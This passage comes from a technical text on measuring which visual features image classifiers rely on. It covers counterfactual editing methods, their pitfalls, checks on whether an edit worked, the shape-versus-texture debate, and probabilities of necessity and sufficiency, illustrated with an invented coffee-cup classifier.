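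|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
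| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

In the top row, nearly all of the 0.21 difference measured on found images comes from the dataset, because a perfect classifier that ignores colour will call 60% of the red bars horizontal and 40% of the green ones, a difference of 0.20. TCAV hardly separates the network that ignored colour (0.76) from those that relied on it (0.96 to 1.00).

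Comparing two drawings gave an estimate close to the true effect every time. Comparing a photo with its redrawing gave about half the true effect in the most lopsided sets, and in one case gave 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. This may be because the code for a red bar still contains some of its redness, so flipping the switch doesn't fully change the colour. On a third set, handwritten digits in various colours, both methods gave estimates within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094.

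For photographs of faces, the true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues used a second generator, StarGAN, to change hair to or from blonde. The photo-and-redrawing estimates came within 0.01 of StarGAN's. This is weaker evidence than a match with a known effect, because both generators could have the same error.

### Recolouring and compositing

The most exact way to change one concept is to control how the image is made. A tester can render a 3D model of a mug with and without its handle, paste a photographed mug onto different tables, or outline the mug and change the pixel values inside the outline. These methods work well for changing the background, adding an object, or changing a single object's position, size or colour.

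*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tests a classifier on pictures of real birds, cut out and pasted onto photographs of land or water, some with a semi-transparent watermark. In the training pictures, the background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The convolutional classifier trained on them was right on 98.9% of new pictures made the same way, but on only 66.5% of pictures with the worst combination of background and watermark. Because the pictures were made in layers, Alavi could swap the background or remove the watermark without changing the bird's pixels. The classifier relied on both, with a measured reliance of 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark on the same scale.

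Pasting leaves traces, such as hard edges, light from the wrong side and missing shadows. If both versions of a picture are composites, most of these traces appear in both and so don't bias the comparison. But the test then measures how the classifier responds to composites, and it may treat a mug that floats slightly above its table differently from one that stands on it.

Recolouring an object can also change its brightness and contrast. Brown is a dark orange, so a tester who turns a brown mug white also makes it much brighter. This sharpens the edge between the mug and the coffee and weakens the edge between the mug and a pale saucer. The tester can guard against this by adding a dark blue version, which is about as dark as the brown one, and a bright orange version, which has the same hue. If the score falls for white and orange but not for dark blue, the classifier probably relies on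 darkness or contrast, not on brown.

### Cutting out an object and filling the gap

To find out whether a saucer affects the classifier's output, the tester can mark the saucer's pixels and have an inpainting program fill the gap to match the surroundings. This works on real photographs and for anything with an outline, but it can't remove a property that has no region of its own, such as a mug's shape or glossiness. The filled-in background may also differ from what was really behind the saucer, and the saucer's shadow may remain on the table.

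Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automated this for any classifier that returns scores. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts it finds in a photograph, for instance "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw".
2. A segmentation program marks the pixels of each concept, and the system drops any concept that the program can't locate.
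3. An inpainting program removes one concept at a time.
4. The classifier scores each edited image, and the concept's contribution is the original score minus the new one, always for the label that the classifier first gave.

The experiments covered two convolutional classifiers and one attention-based one, with 15,380 photographs for each. Removing a concept lowered the score by 47% to 52% on average, depending on the classifier, and the most damaging removal in each photograph lowered it by 94% to 96%. Under the same procedure, CE-FAM, an earlier method that uses the classifier's activations to locate concepts, produced average drops of 44% to 49% and drops of 84% to 88% for the most damaging removal.

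These averages probably overstate how much the typical concept matters, because the formula counts any rise in the score as a drop of zero. If removing meaningless patches raised the score by 10% half the time and lowered it by 10% the other half, the average drop would be 5%. We also learn little from the largest drops when the list of concepts includes the object itself. Removing "macaw" takes the whole bird out of the picture, so any good classifier's score for "macaw" should drop.

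For macaws, removing the concepts "parrot", "plumage" and "macaw" caused large average drops, while removing the beak or the eye caused very small ones. According to the language model's summary of the results, the classifier may not primarily use the shape of the beak or eye. That is possible, but a small drop has at least three other explanations.

Removing a bird's beak changes a few per cent of the picture, while removing its plumage may change half of it. Russo and colleagues record the area of each mask, and in a separate experiment on classifiers that match images to text, they divide the effect by the area. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to area, which may not be true. It would be safer to also remove a patch the size of the beak from the bird's back and compare the two effects.

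The classifier could also use the beak and still give the same answer without it, because the rest of the bird may be enough. A tester can check for this by removing the beak in photographs where leaves hide most of the plumage. If that causes a large drop, the classifier does use beaks.

A third possibility is that the score was too close to its maximum to move much. Suppose (with invented numbers) that removing the beak lowers a score from 0.999 to 0.99, a drop of less than 1%. In log-odds, the logarithm of score / (1 − score), it falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The same fall would take a score of 0.60 down to 0.13. Russo and colleagues report the largest change in log-odds for each photograph as well as the percentage drops, and the log-odds are the better measure for small parts.

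Counting changed answers is even less sensitive. Alavi trained classifiers on pictures with eight planted features that all indicated the label, then changed one feature at a time. A test that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five training runs, because the other seven features kept the answer the same. A test on the scores found all eight features.

Russo and colleagues also checked whether the inpainting itself had caused the drops. They computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two large sets of images differ overall, between the original and edited photographs. It was 0.76 for one collection and 1.20 for another. They describe these distances as negligible and conclude that the drops reflect the missing concepts. The check is too weak to support that conclusion. The distance was small even though the edits included removals that lowered the score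 by over 90%, so it could easily miss a smudge that lowers the score by a few per cent.

### Editing by instruction

A text-guided editor changes a picture according to a typed instruction, such as "make the mug white" or "remove the handle". Most of these editors are diffusion models, which add noise to the photograph and then remove the noise step by step, guided by the instruction. They can change almost anything that has a name, including things that cutting and pasting can't change, such as age, weather or material.

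Editing programs can also change the rest of the image, since they may redraw the entire picture. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) describes a trade-off: following the instruction more closely can damage the rest of the image, while confining the edit to one area can prevent the requested change. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) compared photographs before and after editing with three current editors (Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2). One instruction was to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi. Small shifts in position and shading also changed the pixels in parts of the scene where the content had stayed the same. A person wouldn't notice most of these shifts, but a classifier might respond to them.

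### Checking the edit

The tester needs to know that the concept changed before counting an edited pair as evidence. Generators often fail to change it, with no visible sign of failure. When Alavi replaced the exact background swaps with generated ones, an automatic checker approved the edits, and they damaged the birds in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the approved edits had changed the type of background. Failed edits reduce the measured effect. If 30% of the edits work and the rest do nothing, a true effect of 0.40 will be measured as 0.12.

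For brown, the tester can use the definition from the start of the work to count the cup's pixels labelled "brown" before and after the edit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar check. Its method edits an image's code inside a second network, draws the result, and encodes the drawing again to see whether the intended part of the code changed. The researchers tried it on a classifier they had trained to rely on jets of water when telling fireboats from lifeboats. Based on the codes, 444 water-jet edits were predicted to change the classifier's answer. After drawing, 109 did, and 92 of those also passed the check. For another direction in the code, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", 309 changes were predicted and 4 passed.

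The check only confirms that a number in the code changed, and people may find that the picture changed in a way other than the one intended. For example, a direction named "tracks" turned out to represent a view straight down a receding railway line. Edits along it often rebuilt the whole scene and removed the railway car that the classifier was supposed to recognise.

The next check is whether the rest of the image stayed the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automates this for models that answer questions about pictures. Its program marks the target object, aligns the original and edited images to correct for small shifts, and accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the marked region changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. It retries each failed edit once, which fixes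 about a fifth of them, and drops the rest from the test. A 30% limit is far too loose for a classifier that might rely on the table under the cup, because an edit could change the table and still pass. Dropping failed edits can also skew the sample, because cluttered photographs may be harder to edit.

What counts as "the rest" is partly up to the tester. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target, such as a person's age, from edits that also change its consequences, such as baldness. Similarly, a real brown mug would cast a brownish reflection on its saucer. The tester should leave the saucer unchanged to find out whether the classifier relies on the mug's own pixels, but should change the reflection too to find out how the classifier would treat a real brown mug.

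People should then check the pairs, and they may reject most of them. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a text-guided editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs of faces. Five annotators judged whether each edit was correct and had left the other features alone, and a pair was kept if at least three approved it. This left 230 of 720 edits from one face collection and 144 of 632 from another. Five new annotators then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the intended change was present in 96.5% and 98.6% of the pairs, and hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8%.

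Some of these carefully chosen pairs also differ in makeup, because the editor tended to remove it when making a woman's face more masculine. Rejecting all such pairs would have discarded many otherwise good edits, so the researchers allowed makeup to change. An ordinary classifier trained to detect blond hair gave different answers for the two images in 10.3% of the pairs from the first collection. Some of those differences could be a response to makeup, and in a few per cent of pairs the different answers could be correct because the editor had changed the hair.

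The last check is a sham edit, which puts the image through the same process without changing the concept. The tool that recoloured a mug can repaint it a slightly different brown, and the inpainting program that removed a saucer can fill in an equally large patch of bare table. In the invented example, painting the brown mug white lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.70. If repainting it brown lowers the score to 0.82, about 0.04 of the drop comes from repainting and 0.12 from the colour.

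*When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* (2026) includes this subtraction in its measurements, although it edits a model's internal representation of the objects rather than the pixels. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, so a large sham effect is a reason to find a better editing tool.

The sham has to resemble the real edit closely. Alavi first compared edits with simple changes such as flipping, cropping or shifting the colours of the picture. By that standard, 10 of 30 sham edits counted as real effects, where a sham might swap one background for another of the same type. Images with extreme scores are especially prone to this, because almost any large edit moves them. When Alavi used sham edits as the standard of comparison, none of the 30 counted as real, and every genuine finding from the first round of testing survived. (Alavi introduced this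 standard after seeing the first results.)

Goyal and colleagues ran similar tests on their digit generator. They added a meaningless on-off label to the images at random and measured its effect as 0.003. They also measured the effect of changing the digit itself, which should be large, and got 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because the measure averages the change over ten labels and a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of them by 1. Failing either test is a strong sign that an estimate is wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

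### Generators with biases of their own

A generator trained on photographs also learns which things tend to occur together. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) used two generators to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in the training pictures. One added facial hair that looked artificial, and the other barely changed the faces. A tester who didn't notice that the second generator had barely changed the faces would conclude that beards have no effect on a classifier's output for women's faces.

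Bender and colleagues describe a related problem with methods that search for any edit that changes the classifier's answer. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair, using photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women. An older method, which moves each image in the single direction that changes the score fastest, altered hair colour, apparent gender and makeup together, so the classifier could have been responding to any of the three when its answer changed. Bender and colleagues instead find a separate direction for each annotated attribute, at right angles to the others, and move the image along one direction at a time, staying within the range found in real photographs. Their edits mostly changed either the hair or the apparent gender.

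*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) argues against using generators at all, because when one network nobody understands produces the images for testing another, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the classifier or the generator. In the paper's experiments, one generator turned healthy scans into diseased-looking ones that resembled each other more than the original scans did, as if it had made much the same change to every patient's scan.

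The proposed remedy uses only the classifier and existing images. For a brain scan classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased, and a minimal set of its pixels that was enough for that classification. It then gradually shifts the values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the patch if the classification doesn't change and aiming to stop as soon as it does. The method succeeded for 85% of 560 brain scans within a fairly tight limit on how different the new image could look, and for 67% of 277 skin images with a looser limit on one of the two measures of difference. It did better than the generators when the changes had to stay small.

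This avoids the generator's biases but does not test a named concept. It finds a patch that changes the classifier's output, and someone still has to work out whether the classifier responded to the patch's brightness, its edges or its resemblance to a tumour. The method also needs a varied set of diseased images to draw from.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) still uses a generator, but one trained on a very broad range of pictures, so that it is less likely to share the biases of the classifier's training data. When the method was applied to a blond-hair classifier, its edits also turned the eyes blue. Zeid and Bender take this as a discovery about the classifier, since blue eyes and blond hair often occur together in the training photographs. They also occur together in most other collections of photographs, so the blue eyes may have come from the generator instead. Recolouring only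 the irises would settle which is responsible.

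## Testing for colour, texture and shape

Cutting out a saucer or recolouring a mug tests a classifier on one kind of object. Researchers often ask more general questions, such as whether a classifier relies mainly on shape or on texture across all its labels, and they mainly use two tests to answer them. In a cue-conflict test, they combine one object's shape with another's texture and record which of the two objects the classifier names. In a suppression test, they weaken one property in ordinary photographs and measure how much of its accuracy the classifier keeps. The best-known cue-conflict test suggested that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, relies mainly on texture, but a later suppression test suggested that it relies mainly on shape.

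### Setting shape against texture

The cue-conflict experiment comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They defined a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of elephant skin. A single bottle is not a texture by this definition, but a picture filled with bottles is. By shape they meant all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. The experiment had four steps:

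1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. If any of their four networks misclassified a picture, they replaced it, because a network that can't recognise a texture by itself can't show a preference for it.
2. A style-transfer program redrew the objects with the textures, producing for example a cat with elephant skin. This gave 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and the texture came from the same category, so the researchers left these out of the analysis.
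3. The four networks classified the images, and the researchers converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 categories. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.
4. The researchers kept the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched the shape.

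That share was 95.9% for people. For the networks it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another ten people still showed a substantial preference for shape, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the shapes and go by texture.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture, and found that this bias depends on the training images. When they trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label, the network's share of shape answers rose to 81%.

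The researchers had first tried simpler tests, using black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both, which suggests that the networks needed texture. But they had never seen such pictures in training, and unfamiliar images of any kind tend to lower their accuracy. The researchers designed the cue-conflict images to look more like ordinary photographs.

### Suppressing one property at a time

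Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how well classifiers manage without a property. They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and made four altered copies of each:

- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
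- For global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object. On images 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 37 pixels across.

They then checked that each alteration had changed the intended property. For texture they measured fine contrast and high-frequency detail, and for shape they measured how well the edges matched those of the original. The bilateral filter reduced the texture measure to 0.52 of its original value and the shape measure to 0.80. Shuffling the cells of a 6 × 6 grid left the texture measure at 1.00 and reduced the shape measure to 0.18.

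Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, with an extra button for images they couldn't make out. A network's answer counted as correct if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows each accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs.

| | No colour | Texture suppressed | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
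|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96.9 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| EfficientNet | 98.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 98.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The standard ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape. With a longer and more varied training schedule, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy under local shuffling. The newer EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did even worse than the standard ResNet50. CLIP ViT, an attention-based network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, matched people most closely.

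Counting correct answers at a threshold of 0.5 makes the losses look larger. When the researchers instead took the highest-scoring category as the model's answer, the standard ResNet50 kept 36% of its accuracy under local shuffling. The order of the four conditions stayed the same.

The researchers also trained ResNet50s on medical and satellite images and got different results. Removing colour caused large losses on most of the five medical collections, but not on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. On all five collections of satellite and aerial images, suppressing texture caused large losses, and shuffling did less damage than it had on everyday photographs. This makes sense because categories such as farmland and residential areas are largely defined by repeating patterns. Since ResNet50s relied on different features depending on their training images, we can't infer what a coffee-cup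 classifier relies on from its design alone.

### Winning a conflict and being needed

The two experiments measure different things, so their results don't have to contradict each other. A cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which property decides the classifier's answer when two properties suggest different labels. A suppression test measures one kind of reliance, meaning how much worse the classifier does at its ordinary task when the experimenter weakens a property.

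Suppose the coffee-cup classifier chooses a label by adding up points. A cup's shape adds 2 points to "coffee cup" and the texture of its glaze adds 3. Other objects add points to their own labels in the same way. A cup covered in bear fur gets 2 points for "coffee cup" and 3 for "bear", so the classifier answers "bear". If the tester smooths away the glaze texture of an ordinary cup, "coffee cup" still has 2 points and every other label has none. The classifier therefore keeps all its accuracy without texture, even though texture determines its answer whenever texture and shape conflict.

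Its score does fall, from 5 to 2, but a suppression test that only counts correct answers misses this.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue-conflict experiment had three faults. One is that the style-transfer program spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape took up only part of it. In the points example, suppose glaze adds only 1 point on an ordinary cup, but a texture filling the whole image adds 3. The classifier would then choose by texture in the conflict images, even though shape contributes more in ordinary photographs.

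Two earlier studies had tested this by removing the background texture. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) covered only the background of the original cue-conflict images with white. The share of shape answers from an unchanged ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%. Shrinking the objects to half size raised it to 88%, perhaps because this halves the length of an object's outline but reduces its textured surface to a quarter.

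In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background out in stages. They based their test on one used with young children, in which the child sees an object and decides whether something with the same shape or something with the same texture is more like it. They compared each network's internal activations for the three images, so this was not a purely behavioural test. Every network's preference for shape increased as the background faded. ResNet-50 went from choosing the shape match 2% of the time to slightly more than half the time. They report a very similar pattern when they used the networks' answers instead.

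Geirhos and colleagues had run a control that partly answers this objection. They cut textures into the outlines of objects and placed them on a white background. The networks still preferred texture, although less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside the object, such as the edges of a cat's ears and legs, which style transfer keeps and a filled outline loses. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result depends on how much of the shape the tester draws.

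In another experiment, Wolff and Wolff trained small networks on artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each indicated the label, then tested them on images where these features conflicted. The networks tended to classify by whichever feature covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes, the networks switched to the features that were now larger, and when the sizes were equal, no type of feature had an advantage.

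A second fault is that the textures also contained colour and pieces of shape. For example, parts of chairs are visible in an image meant to combine a boat's shape with a chair's texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. People may have chosen shapes partly because they couldn't recognise many of the textures.

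Burgert and colleagues' remaining criticism is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Burgert and colleagues avoided this problem by using written names. They didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with names, so nobody knows how large the effect was, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a 95.9% preference for shape.

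Kim and colleagues point out two more weaknesses, both in the scoring. A network that gives the shape's label for 8% of images and the texture's label for 2% gets the same shape share as one that does so for 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises both far better. The usual procedure also ignores all labels outside the 16 categories. With this restriction, the average network across a range of convolutional networks gave the shape's label for 20% of images and the texture's for 30%. With every label allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. The shape share calculated from these averages would fall from 40% to 16%.

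Their replacement test shows shapes and textures in separate images and scores a network by how high it ranks the right label among all its labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The result may be near one half partly because they chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and aimed to make the two equally recognisable.

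### A defence of the texture result

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, accepts that background textures were a problem but still argues that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. He trained networks on tiny images of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, on a plain background, so that either shape or texture was enough to tell the two classes apart. When he then swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better on texture alone than on shape alone, so here the conflict test and the suppression test agreed. Kayyam explains the earlier disagreement by arguing that a network can be sensitive to shape even if shape does not dominate when the two compete.

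The experiment shows that networks can favour texture over shape even when the background does not contribute. It is weaker evidence about classifiers of photographs, because these networks learned only two classes from 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels. Stripes and dots also cover more pixels than an outline, and Wolff and Wolff's results suggest that this alone could produce a preference for texture. In the texture-only condition, the texture filled the entire image, which may have made it easier to recognise than in training.

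Part of the disagreement is about what counts as shape. According to the abstract of *Position*, the paper accompanying Kayyam's presentation, evidence of shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments of an object. Burgert and colleagues largely agree, describing the reliance they found as local. Their standard ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy when they shuffled nine large pieces of the photograph. It would be more useful to ask whether the coffee-cup classifier needs the curve of the handle or the outline of the whole cup than whether it needs "shape".

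### Problems with suppression

Suppression never removes a feature completely. The bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, so the 80% that ResNet50 kept does not measure its accuracy without any texture. Kayyam makes this objection, and Burgert and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method.

Shuffling also adds something, because the edges of the pieces form a grid of sharp lines. To measure the effect of these lines, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled photograph onto the original, without moving any pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet50 to 54% of its accuracy, and real shuffling reduced it to 7%. With a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. So the seams don't explain the whole loss, but they may explain a good part of it. (The copied seams also interrupt some of the object's contours, so this control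 slightly overstates the effect of the lines.)

*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2022) avoids the seams by shuffling the outputs of a network's layers instead of the pixels. This requires access to the network's internals, which a behavioural tester doesn't have.

Some networks may handle the alterations better because of how they were trained. Modern training often erases random rectangles from the images, which somewhat resembles shuffling. The networks that did well on shuffled photographs may rely less on local shape, or they may just have been trained on broken-up images.

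The choice of photographs also matters, because most of the 800 were the ones on which a ResNet50 was most confident. This is a stricter form of selecting on correctness. Such photographs probably contain many clues to the right answer, so they are easier to classify correctly without any one clue. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, a ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. The texture loss is about twice as large as on the 800 photographs, although some of the increase must come from the difficulty of choosing among 1,000 labels.

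Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise a more basic objection. If shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog than smoothing does, it will cause a larger loss even in a classifier that relies equally on shape and texture. They therefore tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated

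J = spread between categories / spread within categories,

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

Damage is 0 if the categories are as distinct as before and approaches 1 as they merge. The researchers then compared the effects of blurring and warping the image at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which they take as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

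This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the only reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no seams, and the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur, which removes more texture but also softens the contours. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each, ResNet50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. The damage scale also depends on measurements that may not capture what a network or a person uses to tell categories apart. For now, a claim that a classifier relies more on texture than on shape means little unless the alteration and its strength are given.

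### What greyscale can show about brown

Colour is easier to remove than texture or shape, because converting an image to greyscale removes all of it and leaves the edges almost unchanged. In most tests, accuracy falls only slightly. Jiang and colleagues' five convolutional networks kept between 88% and 95% of their accuracy on greyscale images. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found an average drop of 4.81% for three networks and 1.88% for people. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found a much larger effect in VGG-M, an older network, whose error rate on a set of ImageNet photographs rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. One likely reason for the difference is that the tests with small losses used only 16 broad categories, and telling a bird from a truck takes less colour than telling one species of bird from another.

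A classifier can rely on brown even if removing colour lowers its average accuracy only slightly. Suppose that, on greyscale images, nine of the invented classifier's ten labels keep 98% of their accuracy and "coffee cup" keeps 38%. The average is 92%, the same as for the standard ResNet50, but the classifier has lost most of its ability to recognise coffee cups.

Real classifiers also rely on different features for different labels. Farahat and colleagues found that networks depend much more on how the parts are arranged for some ImageNet classes than for others. Burgert and colleagues compared the effects of their alterations on each of the 1,000 labels and found that texture mattered more than colour for 77.6% of them. Reliance on colour was unusually strong for some labels, including "sunglass", "ladle" and "coffeepot".

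Coffeepots come in many colours, so it isn't obvious why colour should matter so much. The classifier may rely on the colour of the coffee or of the kitchen behind the pot. Some of the effect could also be due to chance, since ImageNet's standard test set has only 50 photographs per label, and the most extreme of 1,000 noisy results will usually exaggerate the true effect. Testing a label again on new photographs would give a more reliable estimate.

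Greyscale has two further limits as a test for brown. It removes every colour, so the classifier's score might drop because a tablecloth is no longer blue. It also keeps brightness, so a classifier that relies on the cup being dark will give the greyscale image nearly the same score.

Recolouring gives a more specific answer. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) adapts experiments in which people name objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in wrong colours. The paper compares a network's accuracy on the same three kinds of image, with shape and texture intact. The difference in accuracy between the original and greyscale images shows how much the right colour helps, and the difference between the greyscale and wrongly coloured images shows how much a wrong colour hurts.

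Burgert and colleagues tested reliance on colour by converting images to greyscale. As an alternative, they swapped the images' red, green and blue values, which produces wrong colours instead of removing colour. The two methods gave mostly similar results, but a network trained on skin images lost more accuracy from the swap than from greyscale.

A coffee cup has no single right colour, so a test for brown has to compare colours that the tester chooses. The tester could take 50 photographs of cups and 50 of bowls and repaint only the vessel in each, keeping its brightness the same. The tester should also repaint brown vessels brown, as a sham edit, and check the edited images as usual. The invented results below are mean scores for the label "coffee cup".

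| Version | Cups | Bowls |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel brown | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Vessel grey | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Vessel blue | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Vessel brown, everything else grey | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Brown raises the score of a cup by 0.12 compared with grey. Blue lowers it by only 0.02, so the classifier responds to brown specifically. Brightness was constant, so darkness can't explain the result. Removing the colour from everything except the vessel makes almost no difference, so the colour of the table isn't an important influence. Brown has a larger effect for bowls (0.19), which a test on only correctly classified cups would have missed.

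## Separating necessary from sufficient features

In the repainted photographs, brown raised the average coffee-cup score for both cups and bowls, but the averages don't show whether brown counts only when the vessel also has a handle or can make up for a missing one. The two rules lead to different mistakes. A classifier that requires both brown and a handle will miss white mugs, while one that accepts either will mistake a brown bowl for a coffee cup. To find out which rule the classifier follows, the tester has to measure separately how often removing brown stops it from answering "coffee cup" and how often adding brown makes it give that answer.

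### Two probabilities

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines one measure for necessity and another for sufficiency. Let C be 1 if a cup is brown and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the classifier answers "coffee cup" and 0 otherwise. Y(C←0) is the value of Y after the tester removes the brown, and Y(C←1) is its value after the tester adds it.

The probability of necessity is the chance that an image with the feature and the answer would lose the answer without the feature:

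PN = P( Y(C←0) = 0 | C = 1, Y = 1 )

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an image with neither the feature nor the answer would gain the answer if it had the feature:

PS = P( Y(C←1) = 1 | C = 0, Y = 0 )

The vertical bar means "given that". Tian and Pearl connect necessity with lawsuits, where a court asks whether someone who fell ill after an exposure would have stayed healthy without it. They connect sufficiency with public policy, where an official asks whether healthy, unexposed people would fall ill if exposed.

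To test whether brown is necessary for the label "coffee cup", the tester recolours brown cups that the classifier gives that label. To test whether brown is sufficient, the tester takes images that aren't brown and don't get the label, and turns the object brown. Correctly classified cups can't be used for the second test because they already have the label, so the tester needs misclassified cups or pictures of other things. These two groups may give different results, since turning the object brown could be enough to get the label for a white cup without a handle but not for a polar bear.

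### The same average effect from two different rules

The earlier pool has 400 photographs of coffee cups, 100 for each combination of brown or not brown and handle or no handle. The either-or classifier answers "coffee cup" if the cup is brown, has a handle, or both. Another invented classifier follows a joint rule and gives that answer only if the cup is brown and has a handle. The table shows which photographs each classifier labels "coffee cup" before and after the tester switches the colour.

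| 100 photographs of each | Joint rule: before | Joint rule: after | Either-or rule: before | Either-or rule: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, handle | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Brown, no handle | no | no | yes | no |
| Not brown, handle | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Not brown, no handle | no | no | no | yes |

Under the joint rule, only the 100 brown cups with handles get the answer. Removing the brown makes all of them lose it, so brown has a necessity of 1. Adding brown to the 200 cups of other colours gives the answer for the 100 with handles but not for the 100 without, so brown has a sufficiency of 0.5.

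Under the either-or rule, all 200 brown cups get the answer. Removing the brown changes the answer for the 100 cups without handles but not for the 100 with handles, so brown has a necessity of 0.5. Only 100 cups have neither the colour nor the answer, and adding brown gives all of them the answer, so brown has a sufficiency of 1.

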